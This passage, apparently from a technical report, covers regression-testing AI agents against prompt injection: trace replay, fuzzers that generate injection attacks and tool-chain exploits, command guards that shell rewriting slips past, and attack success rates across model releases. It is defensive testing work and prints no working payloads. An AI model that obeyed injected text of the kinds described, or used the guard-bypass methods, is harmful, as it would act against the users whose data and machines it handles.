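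Replay has worked less well on more realistic workloads. *NovaFabric* (2026), an evaluation of another open-source recorder, replayed ten recorded runs. None of the replays called a live model, but only two were observed to finish within five minutes. The other eight got stuck on network steps because the recorder could supply the model's recorded answers but not the tools' results. In a later report also titled *NovaFabric*, Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026) describes a newer release that can supply some tool results, but leaves re-evaluation to future work.

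### When the recorded answer no longer applies

A repair to context assembly changes the text the model reads, but the recorded answer was a response to the old text. With the label corrected, the model might ignore the invitation, or it might still ask for green events. Replay can't distinguish these cases, so it tests the harness and not the model's resistance to injected text.

Replay tools differ in what they do when the input has changed. Chronicle matches records by name and count, so the second model call can receive the second recorded answer even if the prompt is different. The system described in *The Log is the Agent* (2026) looks up each answer by a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the entire request, including the system message and tool definitions, so the recorded answer no longer matches if any of these change. Luan and colleagues' tool, SymTrace, stops at the first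 mismatch. NovaFabric's replay also fails by default if a recorded answer remains unused at the end.

Strict matching prevents a tester from mistaking an old answer for a current one, but it would stop the replay on version 1.1 of the calendar assistant at the second model call. This doesn't affect the label test, which has finished by then. The test of version 1.2's confirmation step does need the old answer, so the tester should supply it deliberately as an example of a bad request.

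Counting can fail if a new release makes an extra model call near the start, perhaps to summarise earlier messages, because the later answers may then go to the wrong calls. Song (2026), in *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, recommends matching tool results by the arguments of the call, because an agent may make the same two requests in a different order. Chronicle's counts already allow for reordering when the requests go to different tools, but not when both go to the same one. New requests also need a rule because, as *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) points out, a list of canned responses is insufficient once the agent asks different questions.

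Gonuguntla (2026), in *The Replay Gap*, measured how quickly recordings stop applying after a change of model. Gonuguntla interrupted coding agents about 30% of the way through their recorded runs, rebuilt their working environment, and let either the same model or a different one continue. In about three-quarters of cases, a different model departed from the recording at its first action. On average, only 3% of the remaining recorded steps still applied when a larger model took over, and 8% when a smaller one did. Even when the model stayed the same, only 27% of the remaining steps still applied for the small model and 74% for the large one. Correcting a label is a much smaller change than switching models, so more of a recording may still apply after a label fix, but there is no guarantee that the agent would still take the steps recorded after the changed prompt.

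The tester has to call the model to learn how it responds to the repaired prompt, and repeat the call enough times to account for varying answers. Cut-point replay can reduce the work because the record supplies everything up to the decisive call.

Luan and colleagues tested a similar approach on 536 failed runs of multi-agent systems. SymTrace rebuilt the recorded steps exactly and then let the agents continue live. The original failure recurred in 80.8% of attempts, compared with 68.0% when the agents started again from the beginning. The improvement was about 26 percentage points when SymTrace could reuse at least nine steps, but only 10 points when it could reuse two or three. Everything after the reused steps could still vary. In one case, Wikipedia's server responded normally during the original run but returned an error during the replay.

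### Keeping old recordings useful

A recording can stop working because a release renames a function or changes the message format. Converting the old trace and keeping the bad answer is safer than recording the session again, because the current model might not repeat its mistake, and the new trace would then contain nothing for the guard to block. Temporarily removing the fix should still make the test fail.

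Some recordings should stay in their old format. For example, converting a conversation saved before OpenClaw's February fix could add the origin field, but the test needs to cover the case where that field is missing.

ZenML's documentation recommends replaying a session unchanged before testing any change to it. If that replay doesn't match the original, the run depends on something the recording lacks, and any comparison based on the recording is unreliable.

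Song proposes adding every production failure to a permanent test set once its fix is merged. A formal review can retire an obsolete case, but developers may not delete a failing one to make a release pass. These rules are sensible, but Song offers no controlled experiment showing that they work.

### Private data in recordings

A trace of a real incident may contain a user's emails, files and passwords. An open-source project that added the trace to its public tests would publish all of this.

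Simply removing identifiers from a trace can make it less useful without making it anonymous. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where the Evidence Lives*, tested this on synthetic business workflows with deliberate faults, some of which returned the wrong customer's records. With the original traces, a diagnostic program repaired all 210 faulty cases. When the researchers used five fixed search patterns to replace emails, phone numbers and various keys with placeholders, it repaired only 140. An attacker with a list of customers could still identify the right customer in 225 of 240 traces, partly from encoded copies that the patterns had missed.

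Consistent pseudonyms worked much better. Each customer received an invented identifier that stayed the same throughout a run, so the program could still tell whether two records belonged to the same person. The program succeeded on all 210 cases, and the same attack identified nobody. Xu and colleagues also tried replacing private content with statements about it, such as whether the records belonged to the requested customer. The program did equally well with these statements, but a harness can't assemble a prompt from them, so pseudonyms suit replay better.

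Neither method hid the number of records. An attacker who knew how many each customer had could identify 97 of the 240 customers under every method tested. Removing certain counts from the version with statements stopped this attack without preventing any repairs.

*SlotGuard* (Xia and Park, 2026) describes a tool that replaces passwords and keys with fake ones in the same format, and other private details with labelled slots. The tool is designed for text sent to a model provider, but the same substitutions could be useful in stored traces. Agents completed nearly as many tasks with the altered text as with the original, while generic redaction reduced their success rate to 2.5%.

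Automatic scanning for secrets is not enough by itself. Seyedkazemi Ardebili acknowledges that NovaFabric's scanner can miss passwords, access tokens and most personal data. NovaFabric's usual settings keep only hashes of some tool results, which protects the contents, but a replay can't recover the text the agent read from a hash.

A test of trust labels can avoid much of the problem because it depends on where text came from and rarely on its content. The tester can replace the stranger's whole invitation with an invented phrase, and make the same replacement wherever the model's recorded answers quote it. The replacement has to preserve any feature that caused the flaw. For example, removing line breaks from a recording of OpenClaw's directory-name flaw would remove what the fix is supposed to handle.

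## Fuzzing agent integrations: what generated tests add

A replay test checks a fix against one recorded action. Fuzzing automatically tests a program with many generated or altered inputs, so it can find variants that nobody has reported. It is most useful for finding fixes that are incomplete or can be bypassed. An unchanging test suite is better at detecting a reintroduced flaw, because it runs the original attack on every release, while a fuzzer may never generate that attack.

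Generated attacks can succeed much more often than fixed ones. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang et al., 2026) tested two models that other researchers had trained to resist prompt injection. Earlier studies had reported that fixed attacks almost never worked on models trained in these ways. But a program that could keep rewriting its attack, for up to 248 attempts per task, hijacked one model on 5 of 40 tasks and the other on 12. Part of the difference comes from the number of attempts, since a fixed attack gets only one.

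### The generator, the target and the oracle

A fuzzer has a generator that produces inputs, a target that receives them, and an oracle that checks whether each run failed. For the calendar assistant, a generator could write thousands of invitations with different senders, lengths, languages and layouts. The target could be only the code that assembles the context, or the whole agent, including its model.

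Fuzzers for ordinary programs often send random data and wait for a crash, but this works badly for agents. *ToolFuzz* (Milev, Balunović and colleagues, 2025) reports that a well-known conventional fuzzer, run on an agent's tool for several hours, produced no inputs that resembled realistic use. *LogicHunter* (2026), a paper on agent frameworks such as LangChain and CrewAI, points out that random inputs mostly violate the framework's rules about types and required fields. The framework rejects them with ordinary errors, which a tester can't distinguish from errors that reveal a real bug. LogicHunter instead reads the rules from the code and generates inputs that are valid but unusual.

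The oracle is harder to get right than the generator. When an invitation causes the calendar assistant to recolour events, nothing crashes, and the tool receives a valid request and reports success. The same request would be correct if the user had asked for it, so the oracle has to check it against what the user wanted. Comparing the agent's answer with one expected answer doesn't help much because, as Huo and colleagues note, several answers to the same request may be acceptable.

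A tester can avoid much of this difficulty by keeping the user's request constant and varying only the untrusted text, such as the contents of a calendar invitation. If the user asks what is scheduled for tomorrow, any call that changes the calendar is a failure, whatever the invitation contains. Ordinary code can check this for thousands of generated invitations.

User requests that do involve changes need a more detailed rule. *AgentLTL* (2026) describes a language for rules about the order and arguments of an agent's tool calls over a whole run. For example, a rule could require that the user approve a particular change before the agent makes it. The same record always gets the same verdict, and the harness can also enforce the rules while the agent is running.

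A fuzzer can report only the failures its oracle detects, however many inputs it generates. An oracle that checks only tool calls, for example, misses attacks that change only the agent's answer.

### Tool errors and wrong answers

ToolFuzz tests whether an agent can use a tool correctly from the tool's documentation. It varies the user's requests and looks for reliability problems, not attacks.

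For one kind of test, ToolFuzz searches for arguments that make a tool raise an error, then has a language model write a plausible user request that would lead an agent to use them. For example, one map tool rejects searches of 100 characters or more, but its documentation doesn't mention the limit. ToolFuzz records a failure if the tool raises an error when the agent handles the request. Milev and colleagues report no false alarms for these tests, since the error either occurs or doesn't.

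ToolFuzz also looks for wrong answers by asking for the same thing in different words, such as a "grocery store" or a "supermarket" in the same city. It raises an alarm only if the agent calls the tool with different arguments, the tool returns different results, and a model judges that the answer doesn't match the expected one. Even so, when the researchers checked the 1,156 alarms by hand, 534 (46%) were false. In simpler methods, where one model wrote the tests and another judged the answers, over 90% of alarms were false.

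The failing requests also helped with repairs. When a model used them to rewrite a command-line tool's documentation, an agent's success rate on file-management tasks rose from 21.5% to 30.4%. Rewriting the documentation without those requests raised the rate only to 25.4%.

### Outside text and dangerous operations

*ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) looks for security flaws that may appear only when an agent uses several tools in a row. For example, an agent might search the web for a software patch, download it, save it and run it. Each step is reasonable, but together they can let a stranger's text run as a program.

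ChainFuzzer scans the tools' code for five kinds of dangerous operation, such as running a command or querying a database. It works backwards from each one to find chains of tools that could carry outside text there. It then writes a user request and revises it until the agent follows the chain five times in a row. Finally, it sends a test input through the chain and varies the input's form if the model refuses to pass it on. A run fails if the input reaches the dangerous operation, but every kind except commands also requires further evidence, such as a visible effect.

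The researchers tested 20 open-source agents, including OpenClaw, and found 365 flaws in 19 of them. Of these flaws, 302 needed more than one tool. The researchers checked by hand 200 of the chains extracted in an earlier step and found 183 entirely correct, but they give no false-alarm rate for the flaws.

The count of 365 probably overstates the danger from outsiders, because in 225 cases the attacker is the user. Those cases matter for an agent on a company's server, but OpenClaw's user normally owns the computer and may want the agent to run commands on it. The other 140 cases start from outside content and are closer to prompt injection. ChainFuzzer also writes requests that lead the agent through the chain step by step, so a finding shows that the chain exists but doesn't show that an ordinary request would trigger it. This is less of a problem when testing a fix, because a good fix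 should block the chain for both kinds of request.

In one experiment, the researchers took 100 confirmed flaws and ran the original test input for each five times. It triggered the flaw in only 91 of the 500 runs, while altered versions did so in 443. A regression test that uses only the original input could easily pass on a release that still has the flaw. If the fix is in a tool, a scripted stand-in for the model that always requests the dangerous operation is more reliable than a live model. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* notes that a stand-in also replies instantly and avoids the cost of model calls.

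ChainFuzzer took 68 hours and 120.8 million tokens to test all 20 agents, or about 3.4 hours and six million tokens each. At OpenClaw's early pace of six releases a week, testing every release would take about 20 hours a week on one computer.

### Properties that should always hold

In property-based testing, the tester states a rule that should hold for every valid input, and a generator produces inputs to test it. For example, sorting a list twice should give the same result as sorting it once. When a rule fails, the testing library usually shrinks the input by removing parts for as long as the failure remains, which leaves a short example that a person can understand.

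Agentic-PBT, described in *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (2025), automates property-based testing for Python packages. It is a set of instructions for a coding agent, which works out properties from a package's code and documentation, then writes and runs tests for them. According to *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (2026), the agent then checks whether each failure can be reproduced, whether real callers could supply the failing input, and whether the code is meant to guarantee the property. If it judges the failure to be a false alarm, it revises the test and tries again.

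A manual review of 50 of the remaining alarms found 28 real bugs. The sample came from the 80% of alarms that a model had ranked highest, so the share of real bugs among all alarms may be lower.

| | ToolFuzz | ChainFuzzer | Agentic-PBT |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it varies | User requests | User requests and the test input that passes between tools | Inputs to Python functions |
| What counts as a failure | A tool error, or an inconsistent and implausible answer | Test input reaches a dangerous operation | The code breaks a property it promises |
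| Tested on | 32 LangChain tools and 35 custom ones | 20 agents with 998 tools | Python packages |
| Found | 41 distinct tool errors and 622 requests with wrong answers | 365 flaws | 28 real bugs among 50 reviewed alarms |
| Share of alarms that were false | None for tool errors, 46% for wrong answers | Not given for the flaws | 44% of those reviewed |
| Cost | 5,818 test requests | 68 hours and 120.8 million tokens | Repeated model calls by a coding agent |

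Close to half the alarms were false in both cases where the oracle had to infer what the software was supposed to do. Tests of context assembly can avoid this problem because the developers already know the rule, for example that untrusted text must never receive a trusted label. A generator can vary the text's source and content, whether its trust flag is missing, and what happens before it arrives, while the oracle stays the same.

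Such a generator could also find problems that depend on the order of events. OpenAI's restriction on ChatGPT's Memory feature worked when the agent's actions came in one order but not the other, and a test that shuffled them would soon have tried both. If there are only a few combinations, running them all is better than sampling. With 24 combinations, a random generator needs 71 attempts for a 95% chance of trying a particular one, while a loop covers them all in 24.

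Generated tests can find real bugs in harness code. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (2026) describes HarnessTester, which generated tests for up to 100 functions in each of several agent projects. It found 122 genuine bugs in their latest releases. Of these, 88 were previously unknown, and developers have confirmed 69. These are harness bugs in general, so the result doesn't show how well the method finds prompt-handling flaws.

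### One suite for 11 agents

Projects can learn from running the same tests as everyone else, as Adversa AI's June 2026 survey *GuardFall* shows. It covers the guards that decide which commands 11 popular open-source agents may run. Many guards compare a command's text with a list of dangerous patterns, but the shell (the program that carries out commands) rewrites the text before running it. Several of Claude Code's patches dealt with the same mismatch.

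Adversa extracted the guard from a recorded version of each agent and tested it with 13 to 23 cases from five families, each covering one kind of mismatch. People designed the families, so this was closer to a shared suite than to fuzzing. Adversa then ran attacks on complete agents, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the model, and checked whether a marker file had changed. It found ten of the 11 agents wanting, for different reasons:

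- Hermes, opencode and Goose matched patterns in the raw text. Goose's guard missed 22 of 23 cases and opencode's missed all 16.
- Cline and Roo Code first split the command into parts. In its stricter optional mode, Cline missed 2 of 13 cases, and Roo Code missed 4 of 18.
- Aider, Plandex and Open Interpreter had no such guard and relied on the user's approval, which certain settings remove.
- OpenHands and SWE-agent ran commands in a disposable container. This protected the user's computer unless the user chose to run the agent without the container.

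The eleventh agent, Continue, splits a command into the same parts the shell would. It also checks commands nested inside other commands, and asks the user when it can't tell in advance what will run. None of the 21 cases got through without permission.

Adversa, which sells AI security services, overstates its results by calling GuardFall "universal", since the two containers worked by default. The comparison also favours Continue. Adversa faulted three agents because users can turn off their approval prompts, but Continue's command-line version has a similar setting. With that setting on, 18 of 24 test commands ran or would have run. Continue's guard still blocked the other six, but much of its advantage had depended on someone answering the prompts. Adversa reports these results openly, and also reports that the live attacks worked only when the model complied.

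Adversa AI recommends running the suite on every release and holding the release back if any family of cases gets worse. This is practical because the guard tests take only seconds. The survey covered one version of each agent, so it can't show whether any guard has got better or worse over time, but rerunning it on later versions would.

Adversa acknowledges that a guard is unsafe if it fails any of the five families, and may still be unsafe if it passes them all. Generating new variants within each family for every release would make it harder to pass the suite with narrow patches.

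### Thousands of attacks, few techniques

Developers also train models to resist generated attacks, as OpenAI did with Atlas. He et al. studied whether finding more attacks leads to a better defence.

Researchers ran two existing attack generators, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 69% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks. RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and produced 4,282. They then trained one copy of the model on each set of attacks and tested both copies with three kinds of attack that neither had encountered. They repeated the experiment with a second model, Llama-8B, and with a second training method.

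The table gives the number of tasks, out of 40, on which the most successful of the three attacks hijacked the trained model. In reinforcement learning, the model receives a reward if it does the user's task without following the attack. In supervised training, it learns to copy correct responses. The last column is for PIPETTE, the researchers' own generator.

| Model and training method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
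|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama-8B, supervised | 6 | 8 | 2 |

In *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands* (Help Net Security), Zorz (2026) reports that PISmith's larger collection of attacks gave the weaker defence in three of the four comparisons. But the difference was big only in the first comparison, and if the two results were independent, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten. For Llama-8B, the collections were also almost the same size: PISmith had 1,783 attacks and RL-Hammer had 1,671. Zorz adds that the researchers picked the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already worked on them, so the rates don't apply to ordinary use.

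The experiment shows that the number of successful attacks is a poor guide to how good the resulting defence will be. It doesn't show that adding attacks to a training set makes a model easier to hijack, because it compares two different generators rather than a small and a large collection from the same one.

He and colleagues suspect that the generators kept repeating the same techniques. Once a generator finds a technique that works, it is rewarded for reusing it on other tasks. Both generators had measures to encourage variety, but these rewarded differences in wording, which a generator can produce without changing its technique.

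To test this explanation, the researchers had a model describe how each successful attack worked and merged similar descriptions into a list of techniques. At regular intervals, they measured how well the current list explained a separate set of attacks, on a scale from 0 to 1. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.2, and PISmith's stopped improving after the first two measurements. This is good evidence of repetition, but it relies on a model's grading rather than a direct count of duplicates.

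PIPETTE gives its generator an extra reward when a successful attack uses a technique that isn't on the list. It produced the largest collection for Qwen3-4B, with 8,299 attacks, and its score reached about 0.6. Training on these attacks gave the best defence in all four comparisons, so size was probably not the problem with PISmith's collection. But the generators also differed in how they sampled attacks, so variety may not explain the whole improvement.

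### What to count and what to keep

The same kind of repetition occurred in the ToolFuzz experiments. One of the simpler methods produced 11,326 requests that caused tool errors, compared with ToolFuzz's 999. But those requests triggered only 38 distinct errors, while ToolFuzz's triggered 41. Counting only failing requests would have made the simpler method look 11 times as productive.

Huo and colleagues point out that there is no accepted standard for how much of an agent's behaviour a test suite should cover. Until there is one, a project can report which rules it tested, on which routes into the context, and with how many distinct techniques. This breakdown shows gaps that a total attack count would hide, such as 500 attacks through email but none through calendar invitations.

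The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, can help a tester decide when to stop a generator. It estimates the chance that the next successful attack will use a new technique, by dividing the number of techniques seen exactly once by the number of successful attacks. Three such techniques in 1,000 successes give a chance of about 0.3%. The estimate applies only to that generator, and only while it keeps working the same way. A generator stuck on one technique would get a low estimate however many others existed, so the tester should also try a different generator.

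Keeping every successful attack as a permanent test is impractical. Running each of PISmith's 7,132 attacks 149 times, the number needed to rule out a 2% success rate, would take more than a million runs per release.

For flaws in the harness, developers can group the failures by cause. Suppose a fuzzer finds 300 failing invitations for the calendar assistant. The developers fix the simplest one and rerun all 300, and 270 now pass. Those 270 probably share a cause, so one or two can represent them while the developers investigate the other 30. The representatives should cover each route the text took, because a later change may reopen the flaw on only one route. For fixes in the model's training, no single code change separates the causes, so testers have to group attacks by technique, as PIPETTE does.

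Within each group, the best permanent test is usually the shortest case that fails reliably on the last affected release. The project should save the exact input, not just the random seed, because a later version of the generator may produce a different input from the same seed. A few other cases from the group can serve as the private variants that a public suite needs.

Someone also has to confirm each failure before it becomes a permanent test. With false-alarm rates near 50%, automatically saving every alarm would add many tests that expect the wrong behaviour. Developers would then have to break correct code to make those tests pass, much as OpenClaw's old Telegram test required the adapter to accept usernames.

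## Model upgrades: attack success rates from one release to the next

A saved attack can start working again with no change to the agent's code if the model has changed. For instance, the label fix in version 1.1 of the calendar assistant depends partly on the model's training. If the supplier replaces the model, the label test still passes, but the new model was trained on different examples and may give the label less weight.

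Developers publish some attack success rates for their models in system cards, the reports that accompany a model's release. Anthropic's cards show results for several models side by side.

### From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and Fable 5.1 on 1 September. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports four kinds of test. One uses a fixed set of attacks that Gray Swan, an AI security company, collected through public competitions. The coding and computer-use tests use Shade, a Gray Swan program that learns to write attacks. The browser test uses attacks from earlier work against Claude Opus 4.7.

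Both models had reasoning switched on throughout. The safeguards in the table are against prompt injection. Probes inspect tool results for text that looks like an injected instruction, and auto mode adds a check on the agent's actions. The attack success rate is the share of all attempts that work, except for the fixed set, where it is the chance that at least one of the attempts works.

| Test set | Attempts | Safeguards | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
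|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed set, 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios | 1 | None | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| Same | 15 | None | 6.5% | 1.0% |
| Coding, 40 scenarios, earlier Shade attacker | 200 per scenario | None | 9.70% | 9.26% |
| Same | 200 per scenario | Probes | 2.42% | 2.05% |
| Coding, same scenarios, stronger Shade attacker | 200 per scenario | None | 86.87% | 56.87% |
| Same | 200 per scenario | Probes | 34.09% | 12.80% |
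| Computer use, 14 scenarios | 200 per scenario | None | 2.50% | 0.07% |
| Same | 200 per scenario | Probes | 1.93% | 0.07% |
| Browser, 110 scenarios | 10 per scenario | None | 6.04% | 2.64% |
| Same | 10 per scenario | Auto mode | 0.09% | 0% |

No attack success rate rose, but the earlier coding attacker did about as well as before, breaking 31 of the 40 scenarios on both models. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (24 July 2026) likewise reports large improvements over Opus 4.8. With reasoning on and no safeguards, the attack success rate fell from 7.03% to 0.56% in coding and from 31.5% to 3.70% in the browser.

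Newer models have not always been more robust, however. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 places Mythos 5 between Opus 4.8 and the older Mythos Preview on coding and computer use, even though Mythos 5 had the best result so far on Gray Swan's fixed set. On the July browser test, the attack success rate rose from 0.93% with Claude Sonnet 5 to 3.70% with the later Opus 5. The attacks broke a similar number of the 129 scenarios on each model (nine on Sonnet 5 and 11 on Opus 5), but they worked more often on Opus 5 in the scenarios they broke.

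### Scores that can't be compared

Opus 5 has quite different results in the July and September cards. These are its attack success rates with reasoning on and no safeguards against prompt injection.

| Test | July | September | Change in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed set, 15 attempts | 2.0% | 4.8% | More attacks and scenarios, and misuse filters switched on |
| Coding, earlier Shade attacker | 0.56% | 2.68% | Misuse filters switched on |
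| Computer use | 0.54% | 0.18% | Misuse filters switched on |
| Browser | 3.70% | 2.09% | 110 scenarios instead of 129, and misuse filters switched on |

The September card gives attack success rates of 4.8% for Opus 5 and 1.0% for Fable 5.1, which is a fair comparison. Opus 5's July figure of 2.0% came from a different test, so it isn't directly comparable with Fable 5.1's 1.0%.

Some of the July figures were also mislabelled. For its "without thinking" runs of the Claude 5 models, Gray Swan left the reasoning setting blank, but the default had changed and a blank setting now turned reasoning on. In the July coding comparison labelled as without reasoning, 17.44% for Opus 4.8 against 0.41% for Opus 5, Opus 5 was therefore reasoning and Opus 4.8 was not.

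Older figures are even harder to use. VentureBeat reports that in February, Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a coding test. The difference between that result and the 7.03% for Opus 4.8 could reflect a serious regression, but a stronger attacker would explain it equally well, and nothing shows that both tests used the same attacker.

The same caution applies to OpenAI's models. According to the July card, a single attempt from Gray Swan's set succeeded 3.1% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports OpenAI's own result for the successor, which is 2.87 percentage points short of a perfect score. The two figures come from different tests, so comparing them doesn't show whether GPT-6 Sol is safer.

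### An older model behind a newer name

Fable has misuse filters meant to stop people from using it for hacking or biological weapons. When a filter blocks a request, an earlier model, usually Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic included this fallback in its September tests because customers get it too, so it affects the results.

In the coding test with the earlier Shade attacker, Opus 4.8 answered 99% of the requests sent to Fable 5 and 95% of those sent to Fable 5.1, so the results listed in the table for those two models mostly measure Opus 4.8.

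Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different filters. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that this was also true of earlier editions. The attacker succeeded in 0.45% of coding attempts on Mythos 5 without the fallback in July, and in 9.70% on Fable 5 in September. The attacker probably hadn't changed, because its success rate on Sonnet 5, which never fell back in this test, was about 0.3% in both cards, and it broke seven scenarios each time. A safeguard against misuse had therefore made prompt injection about 20 times as likely to succeed.

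The effect was smaller in the browser, where 11% of Fable 5.1's attempts fell back to Opus 4.8. By the card's figures, about 17% of those attempts succeeded, compared with 0.9% of attempts without a fallback.

paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, states that every successful attack in Anthropic's tests ran on the fallback model. This is true of the coding tests only. Fable 5.1 itself followed the attack in eight of the 29 browser successes, one of the two in computer use, and four of the five single-attempt successes on Gray Swan's set.

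In the coding test with the stronger attacker, Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests directly, and none of those attacks worked. But these were the requests that the filters let through, so they may well have contained the milder attacks. The result doesn't show how Fable 5.1 would have handled the others.

For an agent project, the fallback can replace the model in the middle of a session. paddo writes that when Fable 5 returned in July after a suspension, users complained that it had become less capable. An outside benchmark company found that the model was unchanged and that a filter was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

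### Attackers that adapt

In adaptive testing, the attacker watches how the defended agent responds and revises the attack until something works. A fixed set of attacks that worked on some earlier model can't adapt, so its score measures only how many of them still work.

Shade's two coding attackers show how misleading a low success rate from a single attacker can be. Gray Swan trained the stronger one for longer and on more varied attacks, then ran it on the same 40 scenarios with the same number of attempts. Against Sonnet 5 with reasoning on, the success rate rose from 0.3% to 19.47%. No fallback was involved, so the attacker was the only known difference. Against Opus 5, whose low rate in July had looked like a great improvement, the stronger attacker succeeded in 90.93% of attempts.

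The improvement in July was real for the attacks Anthropic used, but it gave little indication of how hard it would be to find others.

Models attacked in the competitions tend to score worse on Gray Swan's fixed set, because participants tailored their attacks to those models. Anthropic therefore reports only models that were not targets. This makes the comparison fairer, but means the scores measure resistance to attacks designed for other models.

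Shade only partly solves this problem because it adapts to earlier Claude models and then runs unchanged against the new one. An attacker who practised on Fable 5.1 itself might succeed more often than the rates in the table. But Anthropic points out that real attackers rarely know the exact task in advance, and that making 200 attempts would increase their chance of being caught. The rates are best read as stress-test results, not as forecasts of how often attacks on customers will succeed. Anthropic's earlier cards also included a live bug bounty, in which people attacked the newest model directly. The bounty for Opus 5 was not ready when its card came out.

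### Retraining on the attacks that work

OpenAI's 2025 post on hardening the Atlas browser agent describes a continuing cycle. OpenAI trains a new version of the agent's model on newly found attacks, concentrating on those the current agent fails to resist. It then runs its automated attacker again on the new version.

This is a sensible use of effort, but it puts old fixes at risk. Training a model on new examples can weaken what it learned from earlier ones, and the model gets no further training on an attack that stopped working three rounds ago. The post includes a demonstration, but it doesn't give attack success rates from before and after retraining or report a rerun of the attacks from earlier rounds. It is therefore good evidence that OpenAI finds and responds to new attacks, but weak evidence that earlier fixes still work. The number of attacks found wouldn't show whether they do,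 since many of those attacks may use the same technique.

A developer could check whether old weaknesses have returned by saving a few attacks from each round and running all of them on every new version. This would take little work, and a table with one row per round and one column per version would show any recurrence at once.

### Why keep an old set

Anthropic has retired one benchmark, Agent Red Teaming, because its models had been at or near the maximum score for several releases. That makes sense for ranking models, but a set of attacks that all fail is ideal for regression testing because any later success stands out.

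Attackers can also reuse old attacks with no extra effort. The browser attacks that people developed against Opus 4.7 still worked on Fable 5.1 without safeguards in 2.64% of attempts.

The September card gives an even better reason to keep testing with the earlier attacker. Anthropic plans to make the stronger Shade attacker its main coding test from now on. If it had already dropped the earlier attacker, the card would have shown that attacks on Fable 5 succeeded 86.87% of the time, with no earlier figure for comparison. Tests with the earlier attacker revealed that the success rate jumped from 0.45% to 9.70% when the fallback came into use.

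An old set of attacks becomes harmful when people treat a good score on it as proof of general resistance. Projects can avoid this by reporting that score separately from adaptive test results, under a name that makes the set's purpose clear, such as "attacks that used to work".

### Zhou's frozen suite

In *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, Zhou (2026) proposes making such reruns routine. The January paper concerns products such as clinical research platforms, whose makers may have to show a regulator that the software still behaves as it did when they validated it. Changing the model can undermine that evidence even if the product's code doesn't visibly change.

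Zhou's answer is a frozen regression suite, a small set of tests that covers the most important tasks and the failures people have already seen. The project reruns it automatically after any of three changes:

- a new supplier or model version
- a new prompt template, or a new way of ranking the documents that the software retrieves
- a major update to the document collection

Changing an agent's standing instructions or adding documents can matter as much as a new model. Rewording the calendar assistant's instructions might weaken a sentence that had helped it ignore strangers' requests, and new documents can add untrusted text to the context.

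The suite uses the same oracles to compare each new configuration's results with the previous ones. It checks for broken rules, such as a leaked identifier or a weakened refusal, and doesn't require identical wording. The company then accepts the change or rolls it back. Zhou also recommends turning successful red-team attacks into permanent tests and periodically rerunning some tests on the live product.

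Zhou developed the framework from earlier research and work on an assistant in one clinical product, not from an experiment, so it is unknown how many regressions it would catch. An agent project would need to replace Zhou's automated searches for refusal phrases with checks on effects, and repeat each live test enough times. It should also add changes to the harness, tools and safeguards to the list of triggers.

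When a test suite gains a test after every red-team exercise, a fall in its overall pass rate may be due to the new model or the new tests. The simplest solution is to number each version of the suite and run the old version alongside the new one at least once.

### When a supplier changes or withdraws a model

Some suppliers let customers pin a model, which means requesting a fixed version instead of whichever is newest. The project can then decide when to upgrade and run its test suite first.

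Pinning a model's name does not stop its filters or default settings from changing, and a project fully controls these only if it hosts the model itself. Fable 5's filters changed which model answered, and a changed default switched on reasoning in Gray Swan's tests. A project should therefore set every option explicitly, including the reasoning setting, and log which model produced each answer if the supplier provides that information. Because a supplier can change its filters without notice, the suite should also run on a schedule, perhaps weekly, even when the project has changed nothing.

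Pinning a model version can also mean missing security improvements. A project that stayed on Opus 4.8 to avoid surprises would have kept a browser attack success rate of 31.5%, compared with 3.70% on Opus 5. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, ten weeks after Fable 5.1, so projects often have to decide whether to upgrade.

While both versions are available, the project can alternate between them, running the same attacks on each with its own harness and safeguards in place. The safeguards can change which model is the better choice. For example, against the stronger Shade attacker with reasoning on, the attack success rate without probes was much lower for Sonnet 5 (19.47%) than for Fable 5.1 (56.87%). With probes, Fable 5.1 did slightly better, at 12.80% against 15.76% for Sonnet 5.

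Sometimes there is no such period. Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* reports that access to Fable 5 ended on 12 June, three days after its release, because of a US export-control directive. A company that had just moved its agent to Fable 5 could not have kept using it while testing a replacement. Zhou's option of rolling back is also unavailable if a new version fails the suite after the supplier has withdrawn the old one.

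The project has to prepare for this. It can run the suite on its current model as soon as it adopts that model, and keep the complete results as a baseline for after the model has gone. It can also test a second model on the same suite and keep it ready, preferably one from another supplier, since the directive removed Fable 5 and Mythos 5 together.

If the only available model fails, the project can restrict what the agent may do until a better fix is ready. The calendar assistant could be barred from changing events, or could ask the user before every change, as version 1.2 does. In Anthropic's September browser test, attack success rates without safeguards ranged from 0.28% to 6.04% across four models. With auto mode on, one attempt out of 1,100 succeeded against Fable 5, after a fallback to Opus 4.8, and none against the other three.
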